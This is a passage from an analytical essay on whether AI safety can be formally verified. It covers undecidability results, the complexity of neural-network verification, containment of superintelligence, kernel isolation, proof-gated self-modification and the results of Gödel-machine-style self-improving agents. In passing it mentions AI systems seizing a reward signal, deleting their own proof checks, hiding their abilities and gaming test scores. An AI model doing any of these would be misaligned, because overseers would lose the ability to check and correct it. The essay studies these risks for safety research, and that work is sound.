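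Each value of *f* is easy to compute given enough time. But *n* can be any whole number, and the program runs longer as *n* grows. If *n* has a maximum, a checker can try every value. A fixed limit on running time also makes checking possible, because a program that must stop within a million steps on every input can read at most a million symbols, which leaves a finite number of cases.

The step counter makes alignment decidable if its limit is the same for all inputs, but a guarantee that the AI will eventually halt is not enough. The counter is awkward for Friendly AI because Yudkowsky wanted a system that helps people indefinitely. The AI's owners could restart it after each run, but if it keeps its notes between runs, the runs form a single computation with no step limit.

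### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and the facts about who knows whom. A sentence of first-order logic, such as "everybody knows somebody", is true in some of these structures and false in others. A computer can check whether a sentence is true in any one structure by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure, so no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

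The proof represents a halting run of a Turing machine as a finite structure, a table with a row for each step and a column for each square of the tape. For any machine *M*, one can write a sentence that describes a table in which the first row is the starting position, each later row follows from the one above by *M*'s rules, and *M* halts in some row. If *M* halts, the table of its run makes this sentence true, and if *M* never halts, no finite structure does. The negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when *M* never halts, so a list of all sentences true in every finite structure would yield a list of all the machines that never halt. No procedure can produce that list, for the same reason that none can list the safe programs.

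Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible configuration of hardware and surroundings, and argues that nobody can certify an AI's safety across all possible configurations, even if the AI is finite and always halts.

Much as with *f*, each case is decidable, and the undecidability comes from asking about infinitely many cases at once. Gumbau Mezquita explicitly accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the safety of any one fixed structure. The theorem therefore leaves Melo and colleagues' proposal intact for a machine of known size, and also for all machines up to some maximum size, since there are only finitely many of them.

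Gumbau Mezquita demands more on the grounds that a self-modifying AI might end up in any configuration. But the 2<sup>*b*</sup> states of a computer with *b* bits already include every program that fits into it, so an exhaustive check would cover all the AI's later versions, as long as it stayed on that computer. Rewriting its code wouldn't add memory, so the AI would need new hardware to get outside the range of the check. Even if hardware is unlimited, Trakhtenbrot's theorem only rules out a method that works for every sentence.

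Gumbau Mezquita also argues from the amount of computation required, which is the better argument here. In the worst case, checking even one fixed structure is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper's example is chess, which has around 10<sup>44</sup> positions. Chess is finite, so perfect play has a definite result, but no computer could go through all the positions to find it.

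Other questions about chess are easy. A bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, because a diagonal move always ends on a square of the same colour. This argument covers all 10<sup>44</sup> positions without a search. The important question for an AI is whether its designers can make its safety easy to prove, like the bishop's colour, rather than hard, like perfect play.

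### The cost of checking one pass

A single pass through a neural network is a finite computation, so it always halts. In the most widely studied networks, each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it's positive and 0 if it isn't. A verifier for such a network has to prove that all inputs in some region lead to acceptable outputs.

The problem is decidable even though the region usually contains infinitely many points. Once we fix whether each unit's sum is positive, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, which a standard algorithm can check quickly. With *n* units, there are at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to check.

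No known method is fast for every network, because networks can encode hard logic puzzles. In one such puzzle, 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition is like "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that adds up 1 − *x* − (1 − *y*) − *z* outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units per variable can measure its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, so that values like 0.5 don't count. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all the condition outputs and distances 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Such a verification problem is called NP-hard.

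Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) found, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, that the difficulty mostly remains for networks with few inputs or few layers. Determining whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with only one input, provided that the number of layers can grow. Estimating the largest output to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. The obvious method, checking every linear piece, takes roughly *n*<sup>(*ℓ*−1)*d*</sup> steps for a network with *d* inputs, *ℓ* layers and *n* hidden units. That is 10<sup>20</sup> steps for a two-layer network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units.

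In a version of the paper dated September 2026, Froese and colleagues concluded that this method is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Froese and colleagues' argument therefore no longer works, although the refutation doesn't by itself provide a faster method for networks.

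The NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis, so they still stand. Whether any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, is the open question of P versus NP. An algorithm can also be much faster than exponential and still be too slow to use. One that took 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would need 2<sup>100</sup> steps for a network with 10,000 units. If P and PSPACE differ, some safety checks have no polynomial-time algorithm, but this doesn't rule out slower algorithms that are still faster than exponential. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks these in saying that, under the same assumption, some safety checks have no method faster than exponential.

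### Which networks verifiers work on

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers do much better than that on many of the networks people care about. A typical tool first calculates a rough range for the outputs. If this range doesn't show whether the property holds, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one where some unit's sum is positive and one where it isn't, and calculates tighter ranges for each.

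In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the tasks now used to test such tools. One long-used task involves 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per check.

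The largest network in the competition recognizes objects in photographs and has 138 million parameters. Its size doesn't show how much any tool proved about it, and some of the tasks the organisers set on it allow a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers have the same basic design as today's language models but only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of their test pictures correctly. A language model with ten billion parameters has over 100,000 times as many as these transformers.

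Ladner and colleagues also report on networks trained to be easy to verify. One of them labels 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the label is right and stays right if every pixel changes by up to 2 parts in 255. A wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proofs covered only 60.3% of the pictures, and the verifier ran out of time on 14%, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

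One set of tasks deals with language. A chatbot should recognize when somebody is asking whether it is human, however they word the question. The researchers used a language model to turn many wordings of a sentence into points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around these points. The tools then had to prove that a small network classifies everything in the box correctly. A new wording might land outside the box. The proof also covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that turned the sentences into points.

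Proofs about networks can also go wrong because computers are finite. Many verification methods implicitly assume exact real numbers, while the actual network rounds at every step. According to Ladner and colleagues, an input very close to the boundary between two answers may fall on either side, depending on how the software does the arithmetic. The organisers now run every supposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle which side is correct.

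### Transformers and unlimited text

A transformer can read texts of different lengths, so it can run into the same difficulty as *f*. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text once and then accept or reject it, as a spam filter might. It examines whether an algorithm can tell if a given transformer accepts at least one text, which is about the simplest question a verifier could face.

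The question is undecidable if texts can be any length and the transformer calculates with exact numbers. It stays undecidable even if numerical precision grows only very slowly with text length. Limiting the length makes the question decidable, but NP-complete or harder, depending on how one writes down the limit.

Real transformers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so the numbers that mark each word's position in the text must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues show that this makes the question decidable for texts of any length, but also that it is NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the solutions can be exponentially long. It has been proved that no algorithm solves every problem in this class in a time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, so the question would remain hard in general even if P equaled NP.

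A language model that writes to an external memory can do even more. Suppose the memory is a file that serves as a Turing machine's tape. On each pass, the network reads the current state and symbol and outputs a new symbol, a new state and a direction to move, and simple code outside the network updates the file. The rule table of a universal machine is small enough for a modest network to reproduce, so one fixed network can run any program as long as the file can keep growing.

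*The hard problem of hard alignment* applies the reduction from the halting problem to language models. Its example is a model that simulates a Turing machine, writes a harmless sentence about each step, and advocates violence if the machine halts. As before, the conclusion applies only to a checker that must work for all models.

If the file has a maximum size, the agent is a finite machine again and its safety is decidable. But a one-terabyte disk has 2<sup>8,000,000,000,000</sup> possible states, so checking every state is infeasible. The designers would have to find an invariant, just as they would for a program with unlimited memory.

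## Must a generally intelligent machine run arbitrary programs?

A designer who wants to prove an AI safe has to prove something about one program, while Rice's theorem concerns all programs. Some critics argue that the theorem still applies because a sufficiently intelligent machine could run any program. A proof that the machine is safe would then have to cover every program, they say, and Rice's theorem would rule that out.

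Waser's claim about unbounded learning was an informal argument of this kind. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known formal version in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, after circulating a preprint in 2016. Journalists widely reported the paper as a proof that nobody can make advanced AI safe.

### The containment theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs two functions:

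- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and "false" if it wouldn't.
- Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the run if Harm returns "true", and allows it if Harm returns "false".

No algorithm can compute Harm for every *R* and *D*. The proof is the usual reduction from the halting problem, using a program that runs a given Turing machine and then performs an operation named HarmHumans. The proof is correct, but it concerns an arbitrary *R*, whereas the problem was to contain one particular superintelligence.

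Since *R* and the world are arbitrarily complex, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that *R* can simulate a universal Turing machine, that *D* can be any input to such a machine, and that *R*'s language includes HarmHumans. They write that, for their purposes, the superintelligence then includes all Turing machines, and that the containment problem is therefore uncomputable.

The journal version is slightly more cautious than the preprint. It denies only that "total" containment is possible, and adds that in the best case a checker would have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. This doesn't distinguish between blocking harmless runs and allowing harmful ones. A sound strategy that blocks every run it can't prove harmless makes only the first kind of error. Alfonseca and colleagues rule this strategy out by definition, because they require the checker to be complete as well as sound,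 so that a containable machine is free to act whenever it would do no harm.

They also hold that any solution must simulate *R* on *D* to find out what would happen. The proof about the chemical plant's vent is a counterexample, since it establishes, without running the planner, what the controller will never do.

### A safe machine is never undecidable

Suppose *R* is a fixed machine and only *D* varies. If *R* never harms anybody on any input, an algorithm that always returns "false" computes Harm correctly for it. The harming problem can therefore be undecidable for *R* only if *R* does harm on some inputs, and in fact on infinitely many.

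If the universal machine that Alfonseca and colleagues describe carries out whatever program it finds in *D*, including programs that call HarmHumans, then it is easy to prove unsafe. Giving it a program that consists only of HarmHumans is enough, so no designer would try to prove the machine safe.

*R* might instead simulate programs without letting them reach HarmHumans, much as a person could work through a missile-launch program on paper without launching anything. Whether the simulated programs halt would still be undecidable, but this wouldn't affect whether *R* harms anyone. A safe AI might lack a proof of safety for some other reason, as the program *t* does, but its ability to simulate other programs needn't prevent such a proof.

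A critic can reply that a realistic AI will do harm on some inputs, because somebody will find a way to trick it. Its owners would then want to check each input before allowing a run, and would have to accept that their checker sometimes blocks harmless runs. The theorem gives no estimate of how many useful runs they would lose, though that number matters in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues also compare the harming problem with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. Even the five-state case was still open in 2021. The record holder halted after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had determined whether about 40 other machines would ever halt. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that a superintelligence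 would be even harder to analyse because it would have vastly more states.

In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the record holder was the five-state busy beaver, and Coq checked the proof. The lack of design in five-state machines made them hard to analyze, more than their size did. They come from a list of all possible rule tables, and nobody designed them to do anything. People proved thousands of lines of the seL4 kernel correct while some of these machines remained unsolved, because the kernel's programmers wrote it to be understood. The five-state case is therefore a better warning about AI found by blind search than about AI written together with a proof.

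The complexity of the input doesn't prevent proofs either, although Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that it does. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and a policy as one string, and measures the string's complexity as Legg did. For any sound proof system, if *n* is large enough, the system can't prove that any particular string both complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*. The proof is essentially the one Legg used for predictors.

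This is correct, but only because the system can't prove that the string is complex, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. It may still be able to prove that the string complies. For example, if the policy is that a car must stay below 50 km/h, a verifier can read the speed and certify every compliant case, however complex the camera images are. So Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity doesn't follow. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each case, but if the proof system had no proof for some case, nobody could attach one.

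### Running any program for a limited time

CSER replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in February 2021. It accepted that if an AI ran arbitrary programs as subroutines in an unpredictable way, a complete solution to safety would require solving the halting problem. But designers could engineer the AI not to do this. The problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, and CSER doubts that a system that kept running arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent. A sensible system would pick routines likely to finish and to help.

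CSER also uses one of the original paper's quotations against it. Turing wrote that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". Such a person could in principle carry out any program, yet we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the programs they choose to follow. This is a good answer to the claim that universality alone makes a system unpredictable. It offers little help to somebody who wants proofs, since nobody has proved that any person is safe. CSER hopes that designers can make programs more transparent than people, but concedes that complex programs may still have unintended consequences.

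An AI that writes software has to test what it writes, so it would be awkward to forbid it from running unfamiliar programs. Instead, it can limit each program to, say, a billion steps. It can then start any program and get the result of any that finishes within the limit. It loses only the longer runs, and every physical computer eventually has to stop some runs before they finish.

Strictly speaking, an AI that always stops at such a limit isn't universal, because a universal machine has to run forever whenever the program it imitates does. It is hard to see why intelligence would require this.

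Gumbau Mezquita makes universality part of the definition of general AI. The paper's "Expressivity Invariant" states that if a system is Turing-complete and capable of open-ended self-modification, no algorithm can certify that the system, or any adequate verifier of it, is safe. Narrow AI can avoid this limit because it can work within decidable theories, such as Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers. General AI needs whole numbers, and Gumbau Mezquita claims that a system becomes Turing-complete as soon as it can multiply whole numbers repeatedly. This is false, because a function in Coq can multiply whole numbers as many times as its input specifies, yet Coq is not Turing-complete, since every function in it halts.

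### How a kernel limits programs it can't predict

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as train scheduling. An operating-system kernel is a good test of this claim because it is written in a general-purpose language and runs whatever its users install. They might install an interpreter for any program, an AI, or the program *q* that defeats a halting checker.

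In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved two limits on programs that run on seL4. Integrity limits what a program can write to, and authority confinement limits how its permissions can change. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* presents a later proof of confidentiality, which limits what a program can find out about other programs.

In a simplified version, the processor keeps a table of the memory that a program may write to, and only the kernel can change the table:

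1. The program carries out its next instruction. If this is a write to an address that isn't in the table, the processor refuses it.
2. If the program asks the kernel for something, the kernel checks the program's permissions and either grants the request or refuses it.
3. Go back to step 1.

Suppose the table lists only the program's own memory at the start, and the program has no permission to get more. Step 1 can't change another program's memory or the table. In step 2 the program can choose from a fixed list of requests, and for each one somebody has to prove that the kernel's code won't alter another program's memory or extend the permissions. The round can then change only the program's own memory, so the same reasoning covers every later round.

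The proof depends on the kernel's code and the processor's rules, but not on the program's code. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever try to write outside its own memory. But under this kernel no program ever succeeds, so it's easy to tell whether a given program will. This makes the property trivial in Rice's sense, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

The guarantee depends on the set-up and the hardware. The seL4 project warns that integrity holds only if nobody gives isolated components write access to each other. In some memory chips, reading the same rows repeatedly and very quickly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, so a program can change memory it never writes to.

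### Why a kernel can't forbid harm

A kernel can keep a smartphone app out of another app's memory, but Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that launching an app won't set off a chain reaction that ends in nuclear war. The difference has little to do with universality, and *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) provides a useful way to describe it.

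In each cycle, Jilk's agent chooses an action based on its whole history, then receives a new perception. The agent's rules are a set *G* of acceptable histories. The rules are non-trivial if they allow some histories but not all, and viable if the agent can always continue an acceptable history in an acceptable way. Jilk applies Rice's theorem to the function that maps histories to actions to prove that, for any non-trivial, viable rules, no algorithm can determine for every agent whether it always obeys them.

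The theorem needs slightly stronger conditions. Jilk's definition of viability allows whether an action is acceptable to depend on the perception that comes after it. Suppose there are two possible perceptions, and an action is acceptable only if it correctly predicts the next one. These rules are viable by Jilk's definition, but no agent can be sure of obeying them, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every agent. The theorem holds if the perception that comes after an action does not affect whether the action is acceptable, and at least one program can follow the rules.

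Jilk accepts that developers might prove by hand that a particular agent obeys its rules, though they'd have to repeat the work whenever they changed its code. He therefore suggests a "deontological governor", a separate program that checks every action just before the agent performs it and replaces any the rules forbid. Developers would have to verify the governor only once, however much the agent learned. The filter at the chemical plant is a governor, and the kernel is in effect one too.

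A governor must be able to compute whether an action is acceptable, and it must always have an acceptable action to fall back on. A governor that protects memory meets both requirements, because it can check an address against a table and can always refuse to write. Both requirements are harder to meet when the governor must prevent harm.

The governor has to predict an action's consequences to recognize whether it is harmful. Jilk observes that even physics allows only limited prediction, and that an agent among people would also need models of psychology and society, which are much less accurate. A rule like "never kill a human" could list weapons and poisons, but no such list would be complete. A rule against *causing* a death would instead require the governor to determine what counts as a cause. The same sentence about a medicine might save one reader and lead another to take a fatal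 dose, and the kernel would receive identical bytes in both cases.

There may also be no harmless action available. Matthew Fox describes a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and crashing into a car full of elderly people. If the governor blocks every command, the bus goes over the cliff. A rule that forbids all harm isn't viable in Jilk's sense, so designers would have to write a rule that ranks harms, which is much harder to agree on.

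Proving something about an agent's intentions doesn't require predicting consequences, but Jilk shows that such a proof can be empty. Suppose an agent contains a component that announces before each action whether the agent intends good or bad. Developers could easily prove that the component always announces "good", but this wouldn't restrict what the rest of the agent did. Yudkowsky's theorem about trying is more demanding, because it concerns the criterion the AI actually uses to choose its actions. But the designers would still have to connect the words in that criterion to things in the world, which Jilk regards as the hard part.

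### Is intelligence only a matter of outputs?

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They argue that displaying superintelligence is a non-trivial property, so nobody can decide whether a machine has it.

People could recognize a particular generally intelligent machine by what it does. If the test is a list of very hard problems, they can run the machine and check its solutions. A machine that solves them all will do so in a finite time, but no procedure can establish in general that a machine will never solve them. A machine might also hide its abilities, but this problem of deception would arise even if every property of programs were decidable.

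Fox objects that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to intelligence. In Fox's formalism, a trait is any set of machines, and a trait that isn't semantic is syntactic. Fox proves that Rice's theorem holds for non-trivial semantic traits.

A trait that includes a time limit is syntactic, because running time isn't part of the function a machine computes. Fox conjectures that intelligence, superintelligence and morality all include time limits. People would have been less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, and a bus that takes too long to decide what to do goes over the cliff. Fox suspects that containment is also syntactic, because a machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then produce a harmless output, and anybody who could watch the memory would learn the secret.

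If these conjectures are right, Rice's theorem alone doesn't show that such traits are undecidable. Fox does not claim that they are decidable, and the trick used to show that safety is undecidable for programs that always halt suggests that these traits are undecidable too. Given a machine that answers every question sensibly and well within the time limit, we can change it so that it first runs some program *M* for as many steps as the question has symbols, and answers with nonsense if *M* has halted by then.

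If the time limit leaves room for the extra work, the changed machine is always fast enough, and it answers every question sensibly if and only if *M* never halts. If intelligence requires sensible answers to questions of every length, an algorithm that recognized intelligence would therefore solve the halting problem.

Jilk's theorem can also treat speed as part of the agent's behaviour, because the list of actions in Jilk's model may include doing nothing for a moment. A slow answer then appears in the history as a series of pauses. Fox's leak would also be part of the behaviour if the model counted visible memory as output. Fox and Jilk reach different conclusions about Rice's theorem largely because they count different things as a machine's output.

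Fox's conjecture is a more serious problem for Alfonseca and colleagues, who assume that a superintelligence is a universal machine. If an intelligent machine must answer every input within a time limit, as Fox conjectures, then it always halts and can't be universal. Their assumption would then be false for every machine that counts as intelligent.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a human

Perhaps a general AI has to answer any question about programs that a person can answer, rather than run every program. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can reason at this human level while being both accurate and trusted. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". People trust it if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every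 problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts the program *q* from the halting problem. In the simplest case, the system *A* always finishes. The program runs *A* on the program's own text, loops forever if *A* outputs "halts", and otherwise stops. An accurate *A* never outputs "halts" here, because the program would then loop forever, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this short proof, but *A* can't give the correct answer.

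Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other semantic properties, including whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that *A* always finishes and doesn't enter such a state itself. In a version with a time limit *T*, similar to McCarthy's finite version of Turing's theorem, *A* needs nearly *T* steps to establish that a certain program doesn't halt within *T* steps. People who trust *A* need only a short proof, whose length doesn't grow with *T*.

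The definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that a system fails it by missing a single problem. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't argue that humans are better reasoners overall. The people in the proof succeed only because they assume that *A* is accurate, and a different AI that made the same assumption would succeed too.

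This doesn't restore the objection to Friendly AI. A designer who uses *A* as a verifier needs it to be accurate, and already accepts that a sound verifier will sometimes answer "don't know". The theorem also concerns what *A* can determine about other programs, not what people can prove about *A*. However, people can safely reason from the assumption that *A* is accurate, whereas *A* would make that assumption false by using it to answer "halts".

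## Can a proof of safety survive self-modification?

### Version 2 is a different program

A filter or a kernel can stay as its designers wrote it while everything inside it changes, but Yudkowsky's AI would revise all its code, which raises a further objection. If people prove that version 1 is safe and it then writes version 2, the proof doesn't cover version 2, which is a different program. One can treat all the versions as a single run of one fixed program, but then the proof has to cover code that doesn't exist yet. In an exchange with Wilson, Mahoney pointed out that the makers of the first AI must get it right, as must that AI when it builds a more powerful one, and so on, with no mistake "anywhere along the chain".

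Defenders of Friendly AI answer with the proof requirement, the rule that a program may change its own code only if it first finds a proof that the change is safe. To see why this could work, call a version trustworthy if it meets two conditions:

1. It never does the forbidden act.
2. It hands over to a new version only after checking a valid proof that the new version is trustworthy.

The definition can refer to itself because formulas can refer to their own text, much as programs can. The argument then goes by induction. People prove that version 1 is trustworthy. If a trustworthy version hands over to a new one, there is a valid proof that the new version is trustworthy. If the proof system proves only true statements, the new version really is trustworthy. So every version is trustworthy, and none ever does the forbidden act.

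This argument works for a billion versions as well as for two, and nobody has to foresee what the later ones will look like. The second condition prevents a successor from dropping the requirement, which could have happened with the machine that must never halt itself. Because of Löb's theorem, an AI has trouble making this argument about its own successors, but people who trust the proof system can make it about the AI.

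### A pump with a changing planner

Suppose a pump adds chlorine to a swimming pool once an hour. A planner calculates the dose from the number of people who swam in the last hour, which can be any whole number. It must always give some dose, and never more than 50 grams. The planner may also propose a replacement for itself. A fixed program around it repeats four steps:

1. Run the current planner and send its dose to the pump.
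2. If the planner has proposed a replacement with a supposed proof, check whether this is a valid proof that the replacement gives a dose of at most 50 grams for every number of swimmers.
3. If the proof is valid, install the replacement. Otherwise keep the current planner.
4. Wait for the next hour and go back to step 1.

The first planner always gives 10 grams. It proposes a replacement that gives 10 grams plus 1 gram per swimmer, capped at 50 grams. The proof that the replacement never gives more than 50 grams is short, because the smaller of 50 and any other number can't exceed 50, and the checker accepts it. The replacement then proposes a planner without the cap. That planner would give 51 grams for 41 swimmers, so no valid proof exists, and the checker rejects any proof it is offered.

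Next the planner proposes a copy of itself with an extra routine. The routine runs some Turing machine *M* for as many steps as there are swimmers, and gives 60 grams if *M* has halted by then. If *M* never halts, this planner is safe, but the proof system may be unable to prove it. In that case the checker rejects a safe planner, which does the pool no harm.

The first planner keeps to the limit, and each replacement comes with a proof that it does too, so the pump never receives more than 50 grams. Even so, the planner can keep changing forever. For example, a planner could give 10 grams plus 1 gram for every *k* swimmers, with the same cap. Each value of *k* gives a planner that behaves differently, and the same short proof works for all of them.

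A filter that capped every dose at 50 grams would be simpler here than a proof. But a filter can enforce only properties that can be checked from a single output. Whether a secret influenced the output can't be checked that way, because it depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. A proof about the program can rule out that influence.

### What the induction assumes

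The argument needs a proof system that proves only true statements. If the axioms contain a contradiction, every statement has a proof, and the planner could install anything. The checker must also be correct, which the Linux proof checker wasn't. The hardware must work, only step 3 may be able to change the planner, and nothing may be able to change the steps around it. The safety statement must also be the right one. If 50 grams is too much for a small pool, swimmers get hurt even though the theorem is true.

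Only some of these risks grow with the number of modifications. The axioms and the checker stay the same, so people can examine them once, carefully. They could still miss a false axiom that does no harm until some planner finds a proof that uses it. New hardware faults can occur at each modification, so that risk accumulates. Designers can limit it by checking each proof on several computers. If three computers fail independently, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly accepting a bad proof, the chance that all three accept it is one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Wilson likewise wanted many layers of redundancy even for provable Friendliness.

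If safety is tested rather than proved, each new version needs its own tests. Passing *n* random tests without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that a version's failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a failure rate below one in a billion, each version would have to pass about three billion tests without a failure.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a design for an AI that rewrites itself only after a proof. Its initial software has two parts, a problem solver that acts in the world and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software itself, whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function. This function gives a value to the machine's prospects, such as the total reward it can expect in the rest of its life. The searcher then works like this:

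1. Generate candidate programs, together with attempted proofs that running the candidate now has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present software.
2. When one of the proofs succeeds, run the candidate. It may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The machine therefore doesn't make a small improvement if waiting has a higher expected utility, and Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal for this reason. He uses the same feature to address the worry about later versions. The utility of a rewrite depends on everything that happens afterwards, including further rewrites, so a proof that the rewrite is useful must cover them. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change is good according to the current one.

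This differs from the proof requirement in two ways. A Gödel machine doesn't have to keep its own rule. If it gets the most reward by repeating one simple action for ever, it may delete the proof searcher to save time. It also proves that a change is useful, and a useful change is safe only if the utility function is right. If the function counts a reward signal, a provably useful rewrite could help the machine seize that signal, like the green button in Yudkowsky's example.

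Rice's theorem doesn't stop a Gödel machine from improving itself, because the machine ignores any rewrite of its own code that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber adds that humans can't do much with such rewrites either, but that is too strong, because people often adopt useful changes on good evidence without proof.

In practice, the proofs are hard to find. The initial searcher tries every short program that might write one, giving each program half as much time for every extra bit of length. If the shortest suitable program has 100 bits, the search takes about 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as running that program alone. A better searcher would reduce this factor, but the machine must first use the old searcher to find a proof that the new one is better. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, called this kind of search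 theoretically optimal but not feasible in practice.

AI has since become much better at finding proofs, but a Gödel machine can only prove theorems that follow from its axioms. Some would be easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to carry out, a proof only has to show that the machine's expected reward goes up, without calculating it. Most interesting changes aren't like this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether a seemingly useful tool, such as one for running tests, helps a language model depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and that a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the model in another. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove that such a tool would help.

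### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the code around it. Each of 80 rounds has four steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Let the agent study the records of its own test results, choose a new feature and add it to its own code.
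3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. This helped, because scores dropped twice on the way to the best agent. But it also means the system builds on versions that nobody has shown to be improvements, which the proof requirement would forbid.

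One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026), rates an agent's promise by how well all its descendants perform. Another, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also lets the system rewrite the procedure that decides what to change. A third, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives each agent more to learn from, such as several of its own attempts at once or another agent's attempt at the same task. The main tests were SWE-bench, which involves repairing real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has shorter tasks in several programming languages.

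| System | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% |
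| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The systems use different language models, so only those with the same starting score are directly comparable. Hyperagents also worked outside programming. Its score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 71.0%, although the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format.

These are large gains, and no Gödel machine that relies on proofs has achieved anything like them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version was out of reach until language-model agents arrived. But these versions dropped the proof, which is the part that matters for Friendly AI.

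A test score can also mislead. Liu and colleagues tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. The Huxley agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot but scored 13.3% on the new tasks, slightly below the first agent's 16.7%. The Mendel agent scored 26.7%. Hidden tests make it harder for a rewrite to succeed by fitting the test, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions AIDE<sup>2</sup>, a system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

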